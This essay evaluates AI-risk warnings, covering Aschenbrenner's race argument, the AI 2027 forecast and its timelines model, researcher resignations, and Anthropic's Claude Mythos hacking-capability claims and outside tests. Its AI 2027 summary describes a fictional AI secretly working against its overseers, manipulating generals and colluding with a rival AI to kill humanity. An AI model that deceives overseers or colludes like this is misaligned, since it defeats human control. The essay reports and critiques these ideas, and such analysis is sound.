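Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that Aschenbrenner launched an investment firm focused on AGI alongside the essay. The fund, Situational Awareness LP, manages over $1.5 billion, according to an undated course page from Aalborg University. Aschenbrenner ended the essay's chapter on data centres with what amounts to a stock tip, hinting that the AI boom was "not even close to fully priced in" to the shares of Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC.

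This gives him an interest in being believed. An investor who owns such shares gains when other people come to believe the forecast, even before anyone knows whether it is right. A government crash programme would buy huge numbers of chips, so a race would also be good for those shares, whether or not it made anyone safer.

The fund is also evidence that the forecast is sincere, because a fund built around AGI should do badly if AI stalls. Its manager may be risking less than it seems, since fund managers usually invest mostly other people's money and keep a share of the gains without having to repay losses. Still, someone who privately expected AI to stall would be unlikely to stake a career on AGI.

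But Aschenbrenner's fund is a bet on only the technical half of the essay. It can make money if companies keep buying chips and electricity, even if China never tries to build superintelligence and a lead does nothing for safety. To stake as much on the race claim, he would have to make a bet he would lose if, say, no Chinese state programme had come to light by 2028. His conduct supports his security warnings somewhat better, since the Aalborg page says he raised such concerns at OpenAI before his dismissal, when he had no fund to promote.

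### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against a race from assumptions much like Aschenbrenner's. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and put their own survival first. On those assumptions, China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence and would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack it. Haste would also make the builders more likely to lose control of the system. If they kept control, the winning government would hold enough power to undermine liberal democracy at home.

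Aschenbrenner saw part of this problem. In a note to the chapter on China, he wrote that rivals would have a big incentive to disable each other's computing clusters before one side gained a permanent lead. He hoped that a generous offer would calm China once it knew it had lost. But China would have the most reason to attack at that point, and to accept the offer it would have to trust a promise that America could soon break with few consequences.

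Rendall and colleagues say of Aschenbrenner's plan that it is "not clear just how this was to work". In their reading, he assumed that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. He feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and they answer that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in America. A lead would allow the United States to pause and work on safety, but they doubt that Washington would choose to, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

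Trying to widen a lead can also shrink it. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and gains another six by hurrying. If the alarm then spurs China to make up nine months, the American lead falls to nine months, and both countries have taken less care. These numbers are invented, and the result would differ if China lacked the chips to speed up.

The critics' case also has weak points. Rendall and colleagues concede that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that seems harmless. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. If Fearon is right, the assumption of a decisive advantage is false, which undermines much of the case for both the race and the trap.

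The critics are also not fully independent of one another. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Leonard Dung contributed to that paper, to the one by Rendall and colleagues, and to *Against racing to AGI*. The first two papers also cite *The Manhattan Trap*. Agreement among these four papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be.

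### The best reply on the essay's behalf

A defender could point out that Aschenbrenner feared a close race more than anything else. He thought the United States had a lead and was about to give it away through carelessness. He considered securing the laboratories perhaps the most urgent step, and it would be worth doing even if China had no AGI programme. It would keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other governments, and secure, isolated computers would also help researchers contain a system that had slipped out of their control. However, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) warns that protecting a model's weights from foreign governments would take a level of security never seen before.

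The defender could then ask the critics how their agreement would survive cheating. Aschenbrenner compared the problem to nuclear arms control. In the 1980s each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a treaty could survive some cheating because a few hidden warheads would have changed little. If both had agreed to cut to almost none, whoever hid a few dozen would have dominated the other. He thought a ban on superintelligence would be like the second case, because a secret project's lead of a few months could be decisive.

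This is a serious objection, and Rendall and colleagues accept that whether anyone could verify such an agreement is a key question. They add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make cheating even easier. But Aschenbrenner's own plan also ends in an agreement that China would have to keep, and American inspectors would need ways to check it. Governments could start work on those methods now, while neither side is clearly winning and both still have a reason to bargain.

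## AI 2027, a 2025 forecast that warned against a race

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the same month as Aschenbrenner, and he too thought superintelligence could arrive within a few years. But he feared that a race to build it would end in disaster. A year later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how that might happen, in a scenario that starts in mid-2025 and covers much of 2027 month by month.

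AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any person. In September, its safety researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and they ask to stop using it. Others answer that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent, a Chinese company, is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide, and the story splits into two endings from there.

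In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The AI systems on each side persuade the generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons. The AI systems then strike a bargain with each other, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

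In the slowdown ending, humans stay in control. The vote is 6–4 for slowing down. OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4, returns to a less capable model whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead. The president then makes five American rivals sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%.

AI 2027 was published with long supporting forecasts, the code behind its dates, and an offer of prizes for rival scenarios. It mostly extends measured trends up to the end of 2026 and describes its forecast as less certain after that, when AI might improve up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

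### The year in the title

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but they also thought it would probably not arrive by then. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes to the scenario that the authors' medians, the dates by which each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. A forecast's most likely year can come well before its median, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but might take decades.

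In the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, every author's median was later than 2027, but they kept the dates.

They disclosed this in the first footnote, which many readers evidently missed, and in November 2025 they moved it to the foreword. When they published a new model at the end of that year, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such articles contained substantial errors. Some reports had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. The authors had put the year in the title, and they accepted part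 of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians prominently.

### How the timelines model works

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The AI must also be efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

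Their simpler method uses METR's measure of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. The calculation has five steps.

1. **Starting point.** In March 2025 the best model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability.
2. **Target.** Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's kind of task, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic guessed six weeks.
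3. **Speed.** METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months since 2024. The forecasters settled on 4.5 months.
4. **Shape.** Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take longer.
5. **Adjustments.** They added about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies keep better models in-house, and allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

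The fourth step has the largest effect. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each takes a little over 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that is 73 months, which ends in spring 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 37 months and ends in spring 2028. (Both dates leave out the fifth step.)

In the accelerating version, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so AI could do tasks of any length by December 2028. The starting point hardly matters. If the best model in March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, AI would reach Lifland's target less than four months later than otherwise forecast in the accelerating version, but more than two years later in the steady version. Lifland answers that anyone who starts from a much lower horizon should also think acceleration less likely at that point,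 because the arguments for it are stronger for long tasks. For people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day ones, but it was unknown whether this is true of AI.

Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a fitted curve suggested that models would match the best humans in 2026. The forecasters then estimated how many months it would take, at the 2024 pace of progress, to get from there to a superhuman coder. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, six for working without constant feedback, seven for cost and speed, and smaller amounts for other gaps. The central estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Their median dates for a superhuman coder under this method were 2028, 2027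 and 2032, respectively.

The model makes its authors' judgements visible but still depends on them. They acknowledged in a disclaimer added in December 2025 that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### Errors and corrections

Critics found real faults. Within about a month, Lifland had revised both methods in response to comments from Peter Johnson.

| Lifland's method | Version | Most likely year | Median | 80% range |
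|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizons | May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| RE-Bench and gaps | April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| RE-Bench and gaps | May 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each advance tends to take more research than the last. This change moved the time-horizon median back by 13 months.

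A pseudonymous critic then analysed the code and showed that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not match a typical run of their model. The forecasters apologised, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, and conceded that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model.

In December 2025 the forecasters also disclosed a bug. The code was meant to speed up AI research gradually as AI took over more of the work. In one example, halfway to a superhuman coder, research should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug moved the median forecast about nine months earlier. On 31 December they published a replacement model.

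Most of these corrections moved the dates later, which suggests that the authors were not careful enough in checking results that matched their expectations. But they never relied on the model alone. In April 2025, after allowing for things the model left out, Lifland's overall median was already 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028. By early 2026, Lifland's median for the full automation of coding had moved to the early 2030s, and Kokotajlo's was 2029.

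### How the predictions turned out

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, while most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
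| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start on US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors expected spending on chips and staff to grow more slowly later, so they estimated that the transition would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

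The 65% depends on several choices. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those concern computing power, so the authors averaged by category. They scored progress on time horizons at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. Compared with the faulty graph, the score was only 66%. The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. They explained in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. There is little evidence on the size of that speed-up. A METR trial found that programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, while the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was later that AI doubled their coding output.

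Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. In a survey that Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project analysed, participants expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Progress then seems to have picked up. Around the middle of 2026, the authors estimated it at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than the 4.5 months in the model. The longest horizon at 50% reliability grew from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours. Steady doubling every 4.5 months would have brought it to about 22 hours, and the accelerating version of the model would have brought it to about 48.

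METR's figures support AI 2027 more on the speed of progress than on its acceleration. METR had already estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months for the period since 2024, so the trend has stayed fast without clearly getting faster.

AI progress also looks well behind the scenario on this measure. In a typical run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, AI can do three-week tasks (about 120 working hours) with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. In 2025 METR found that a model's horizon at 80% reliability was about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a 27-hour horizon at 50% implies about five hours at 80%. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would need about another 16 months to reach 120 hours. METR's newer tasks are harder, which may exaggerate the shortfall, but a superhuman coder by March 2027 now looks unlikely.

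In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*. He correctly predicted that models would reason step by step in text and do better when given more computation while answering, that companies would spend $100 million on a training run, and that the United States would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips. Aschenbrenner did less well on political predictions like the one about export controls. Kokotajlo also expected AI to transform propaganda, but an *AI 2027* author has since acknowledged that it "hasn't been as effective as feared".

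Much of the praise for this record comes from the authors themselves. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls Kokotajlo's accuracy "eerie" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). There is also a selection effect, because the 2021 forecast became well known after much of it had come true, and few people remember the forecasts from that year that failed. *AI 2027* is a better test because it was famous before anyone could check its predictions.

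### Whether the scenario spread the race story

AI 2027 warns against racing, but its plot depends on a close rival. In mid-2026, in the chapter "China Wakes Up", China's leader commits fully to AI and begins to nationalise AI research. China sends more than 80% of its new chips to a guarded zone beside a nuclear power station. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. Without these events, DeepCent would probably be much further behind in September 2027, and OpenBrain's executives would lose their best argument for keeping Agent-4.

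By December 2026 there was no public sign that China had merged its AI companies or gathered its chips in one place. This part of the scenario appears to have been wrong, or at least early.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that millions of people had read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance in May 2025 about pausing AI, Vance worried that China would not pause too. He could easily have had this worry before he read the scenario, but reading it had evidently not changed his mind.

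Lifland admits on AXRP that a specific forecast is less likely to be true than a vague one, though he thinks specific hypotheses are worth having even when each is unlikely. But vivid detail can make a story more believable even as it makes the story less probable, and a reader may remember China's nationalised project as the expected outcome rather than as one possibility among many.

Kokotajlo and Lifland deny that they want to bring the race about. They write that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but "we emphatically are not doing this". The scenario is consistent with their denial, since its characters destroy humanity by acting on race claims. Readers may still respond to AI 2027 in ways that Kokotajlo and Lifland did not intend.

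The effect of *AI 2027* depends on which half of the story a reader believes. In the trust dilemma between countries A and B, holding back was worth 4 to A if B also held back and nothing if B raced, and it made sense only if A thought B was more than two-thirds likely to hold back. A reader convinced by *AI 2027* that the winner would lose control of its AI might value racing at only 1, whatever the other country does. Holding back then makes sense if the other country is more than 25% likely to do the same, so the scenario could make this reader more pessimistic about China and yet more willing to hold back. A reader who believes the part about China but doubts the part about Agent-4 will become more eager to race.

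The slowdown ending may have added to the problem. In it, the United States and China discuss a treaty in December 2027 but agree on nothing. The United States keeps control by concentrating its chips, tightening export controls and sabotaging Chinese data centres. This is close to Aschenbrenner's advice to use a lead to buy time for safety. The authors insisted that this ending was not a recommendation either. They had tried writing one closer to their hopes, in which both countries' leading projects stopped and signed a treaty, but they didn't publish it with the scenario.

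AI Futures Project published its recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, 15 months later, in July 2026. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries advance slowly and in the open. They would disclose everything except their models' weights so outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo told Axios it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably would not listen.

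Plan A answers the criticism that the AI 2027 team could only describe a race, but it has to deal with cheating, which AI 2027 had already discussed. If both countries switched off their AI chips, a hidden site with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at only about 5% of the former speed. That would be tolerable for a while, but over the years it would favour whichever side was better at smuggling and spying. Special hardware that reports what each chip is doing would allow more work to continue, if each country let the other help design and install it. In the scenario, the engineers think such a scheme could work, but the politicians refuse because neither side wants to be seen giving in.

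### What it costs to give a warning

Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI is one of the best-known costly signals in AI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that by his account made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take the shares back. The signal still counts because he expected to lose them when he refused to sign.

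His choice is strong evidence that he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI and was not doing so for money. But it is not evidence about 2027 or China in particular, because he made it a year before *AI 2027* came out and would presumably have done the same if his median forecast had been 2035.

He has also gained fame and access to officials since then. His group does not sell AI models, but it has some connection to the industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists among its members Jonas Vollmer, a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic. Admitting to a bug that made the forecast look more alarming was a smaller sacrifice, but it is better evidence about the quality of the work than the shares are.

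Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached a much larger audience. He announced it on X after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his charge that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

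That is a good reply to people who call such warnings marketing. An employee who talked up the danger to raise the share price would have waited two months. Coxon did gain attention, as the post got about 115 million views within days, but few people could have counted on that.

Sincere people can be wrong, however, and the public hears mainly about those who quit. Suppose 2,000 researchers work at the leading companies, and each has a 0.5% chance of resigning in public alarm if the danger is small and a 1% chance if it is grave. About 10 would resign in the first case and 20 in the second, so at least one resignation is almost certain either way. An outsider can therefore learn very little about the danger from a single resignation, but could learn more from the number of resignations over several years, especially alongside the views of those who stayed.

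Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger's job puts him in a position to know whether a plan exists, and the admission embarrasses his employer, so his statement is stronger evidence on that point than Coxon's resignation. Their views on whether superintelligence would escape human control are not independent evidence, because they worked at the same company and probably drew on much of the same research.

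## Claude Mythos, a danger announced by the company that sells the model

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he could say that he no longer gained from talking up its technology. Anthropic itself still stood to gain in April 2026, when it announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that it would not offer the model to the public. A company that calls its own product dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. But outsiders soon tested much of what Anthropic had claimed, so this warning is easier to judge than most.

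### What Anthropic showed and what it withheld

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, claimed that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an attacker in, and exploiting it means working out how to use it in an attack. The announcement also said that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

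Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The company's researchers published their evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a layer that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an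 ordinary user's machine.

Carlini and colleagues also described a few flaws that developers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They withheld more than 99% of the flaws they found, because these had not yet been fixed and publishing them would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

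As a partial remedy, they published a cryptographic hash for each of several unpublished findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that gives the same code. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had that document in April. Until then the hash proves very little, and the researchers pointed out that the hidden files could be empty.

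The claim of thousands of serious flaws rested partly on extrapolation. Contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The researchers then estimated how many serious flaws there would be if the remaining reports held up equally well. But under their procedure, the most serious findings went to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not have been typical.

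They also wrote that models already on sale were "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities", though much worse at exploiting them. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had been most worried by Mythos's ability to carry an attack through from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Much of the later argument would have been shorter if the announcement had distinguished as clearly between finding flaws and exploiting them.

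### The case that it was advertising

Within a week, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "This is very much a PR play by Anthropic—and it worked," according to Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026). He added that reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute sees a new form of an old sales tactic, with AI companies spreading fear about their own products instead of their competitors'.

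The critics have a precedent in OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4. AI companies publish these documents, which describe a model's tests and failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the GPT-4 card included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and human help behind that story. Since no law required OpenAI to publish the card, the article suggests that such stories are "the best advertising money can’t buy".

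Outsiders also could not try Mythos. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who paraphrased the company's position as "we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself". The technology writer Om Malik, in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), saw the problem in the name, since a *mythos* is a story that people receive rather than verify.

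Some critics went further and disputed that the model was special. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cites a test of eight existing models, all of which found a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. *Against credulous AI hype* points out that when Anthropic removed two bugs from one of its own tests, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, concluded that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*.

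Anthropic's warnings have also coincided with its efforts to raise money. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* does not discuss Mythos, but it notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after its head, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of AI. By mid-June the company had also filed to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026). The linguist Emily Bender says such warnings draw attention away from harms that AI companies already cause, such as environmental damage and exploited labour (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

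The combined charge is that Anthropic would have profited from the announcement whether or not it was true, withheld nearly all the evidence, and presented as a breakthrough something that cheaper models could largely do already. This is a strong case for demanding outside tests. But only the point about cheaper models could show that the warning was wrong, since a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. The 17 days are also weak evidence, because a company would normally take longer to arrange a $30 billion investment.

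The critics thought the risk from AI hacking was real, but that Anthropic had exaggerated how much its own model stood out. Schneier thought that AI systems in general were already "superhumanly good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Marcus thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation.

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had made a similar announcement seven years earlier. On 14 February 2019 it said it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word in a text, because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

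Two future founders of Anthropic were involved with GPT-2. Amodei co-wrote the paper, and Jack Clark ran OpenAI's policy work. The warning is therefore part of their track record, and it doesn't make them more credible. No great wave of machine-written propaganda followed once anyone could download the full model. The precaution had ended by then, so it is a weak defence to say that the warning only looks false because people heeded it. Critics can also point to OpenAI's financial interests, since it set up a profit-making arm the month after the announcement and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

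OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and had not said that disaster was likely. It also had to guess what people would do with fluent text, but Anthropic could point to flaws in particular programs, and their maintainers could say whether the flaws were real.

### What the restriction cost Anthropic

Anthropic gained a great deal of publicity and a reputation for restraint. More than 50 important organisations were learning to use its best model and would later pay for it, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Anthropic was already discussing the model's abilities with US officials. Potential investors now had reason to believe that the company was ahead of its rivals.

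On the other hand, the company gave up sales to everyone else and gave OpenAI time to catch up. The $100 million in free use was a smaller sacrifice than the figure suggests, because running the model costs less than its list price, and many companies give away a product to win customers. The $4 million was cash, but Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two months before. Anthropic also risked a government believing the warning and acting on it, which happened in June.

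Amodei has largely given up the argument that frightening people turns them against AI and so costs AI companies money. In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted in August, he said he did not think warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of the public's distrust.

The restriction was therefore a costly signal but a weak one, because a company that did not believe its own warning might still have given up a few months of sales for this much attention.

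### Who checked, and with what access

The developer Simon Willison judged on the day of the announcement that the restriction was justified, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). His opinion was informed, but it relied on Anthropic's evidence rather than an independent test. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, whom critics accused of alarmism over an explanatory video about Mythos, was less sure and put himself at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

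Better evidence came from people who had used the model or compared published results. They depended on Anthropic to very different degrees.

| Source | What it worked from | Connection with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The model, in the institute's own tests | Government body, but needed Anthropic to supply the model |
| Mozilla, which makes Firefox | An early version, run on Firefox's code | Already working with Anthropic |
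| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | The model, run on its own code | Launch partner that also sells access to the model |
| Maintainers of curl, a widely used code library | The model's findings in their code | No stake in the model's sales |
| AISLE, a security startup | Flaws that Anthropic had made public | Sells AI security tools of its own |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Published scores and reports | Separate, but some of the scores came from Anthropic |

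AWS's support is the least independent. *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) calls Mythos "a fundamentally new model class", but it is an advertisement for an AWS service. AWS's parent company, Amazon, is also a large investor in Anthropic. AWS would probably have said much the same about a model that was only slightly better, so its praise is very weak evidence.

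The AI Security Institute has some stake in AI dangers because its job is to study them, but it doesn't sell AI and it designed its own tests. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

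In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation six times out of ten and solved a second one that the earlier version had failed to solve. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* presented this as the model gaining new abilities within a month. But according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the institute had first been given an early version to test, and Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger one since 7 April. The mix-up also misled sceptics, some of whom had compared the early version with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reasonably concluded that the two were about equal.

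Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found in Firefox, compared with 22 from its earlier work with Opus 4.6. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that the model was as capable as the world's best security researchers, though it had found nothing an elite human could not have found. Mozilla had some reason to praise a partner, but companies are usually reluctant to announce security flaws in their own products. Despite his doubts about the publicity, Schneier called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

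Outsiders cannot easily confirm the count, so they have to take Mozilla's word for it. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* found only three entries credited to Claude in Mozilla's official advisory. Both numbers may be right, because Mozilla often groups many bugs under one entry.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

In a review published in June, Epoch AI considered the two skills separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is less certain than Mythos's jump above the trend. Anthropic made one of the tests that contributed most to the index, but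 the others included the AI Security Institute's simulations.

Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI could not tell how much of this increase came from the better model and how much from the enormous search that Project Glasswing had paid for. If discoveries rise in proportion to effort, organisations searching about 3.6 times as hard with an older model would produce the same 262% increase.

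There are signs that older models could have found much of this. AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, and AISLE has a business reason to show that nobody needs Mythos. The result from curl is stronger evidence. The curl maintainers had already used several AI tools on their heavily checked code. Mythos then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

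Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly much better at exploiting flaws. It considered the model's practical advantage in finding them uncertain, and thought it probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. So the critics were right that Anthropic's headline number, the thousands of flaws, did not show a leap, but those who called the whole announcement hype were wrong about exploitation, which had worried Anthropic's researchers most.

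The seven months also limited what the restriction could achieve. If the trend continued, other models would reach the same level by about November 2026, and Anthropic's partners would have only months to fix their software. Anthropic had said in April that such abilities would soon spread.

### A public version nine weeks later

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that in less than three months the company had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

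This timetable doesn't contradict the April announcement, though it looks like an advertiser's. In April Anthropic said that it would not release Mythos Preview, but that it eventually wanted to sell models of that class once it had safeguards. Fable 5 refused dangerous hacking and biology requests or passed them to a weaker model. Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, went only to selected organisations. In September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5's successor to vetted partners, long after any publicity from the first restriction had faded.

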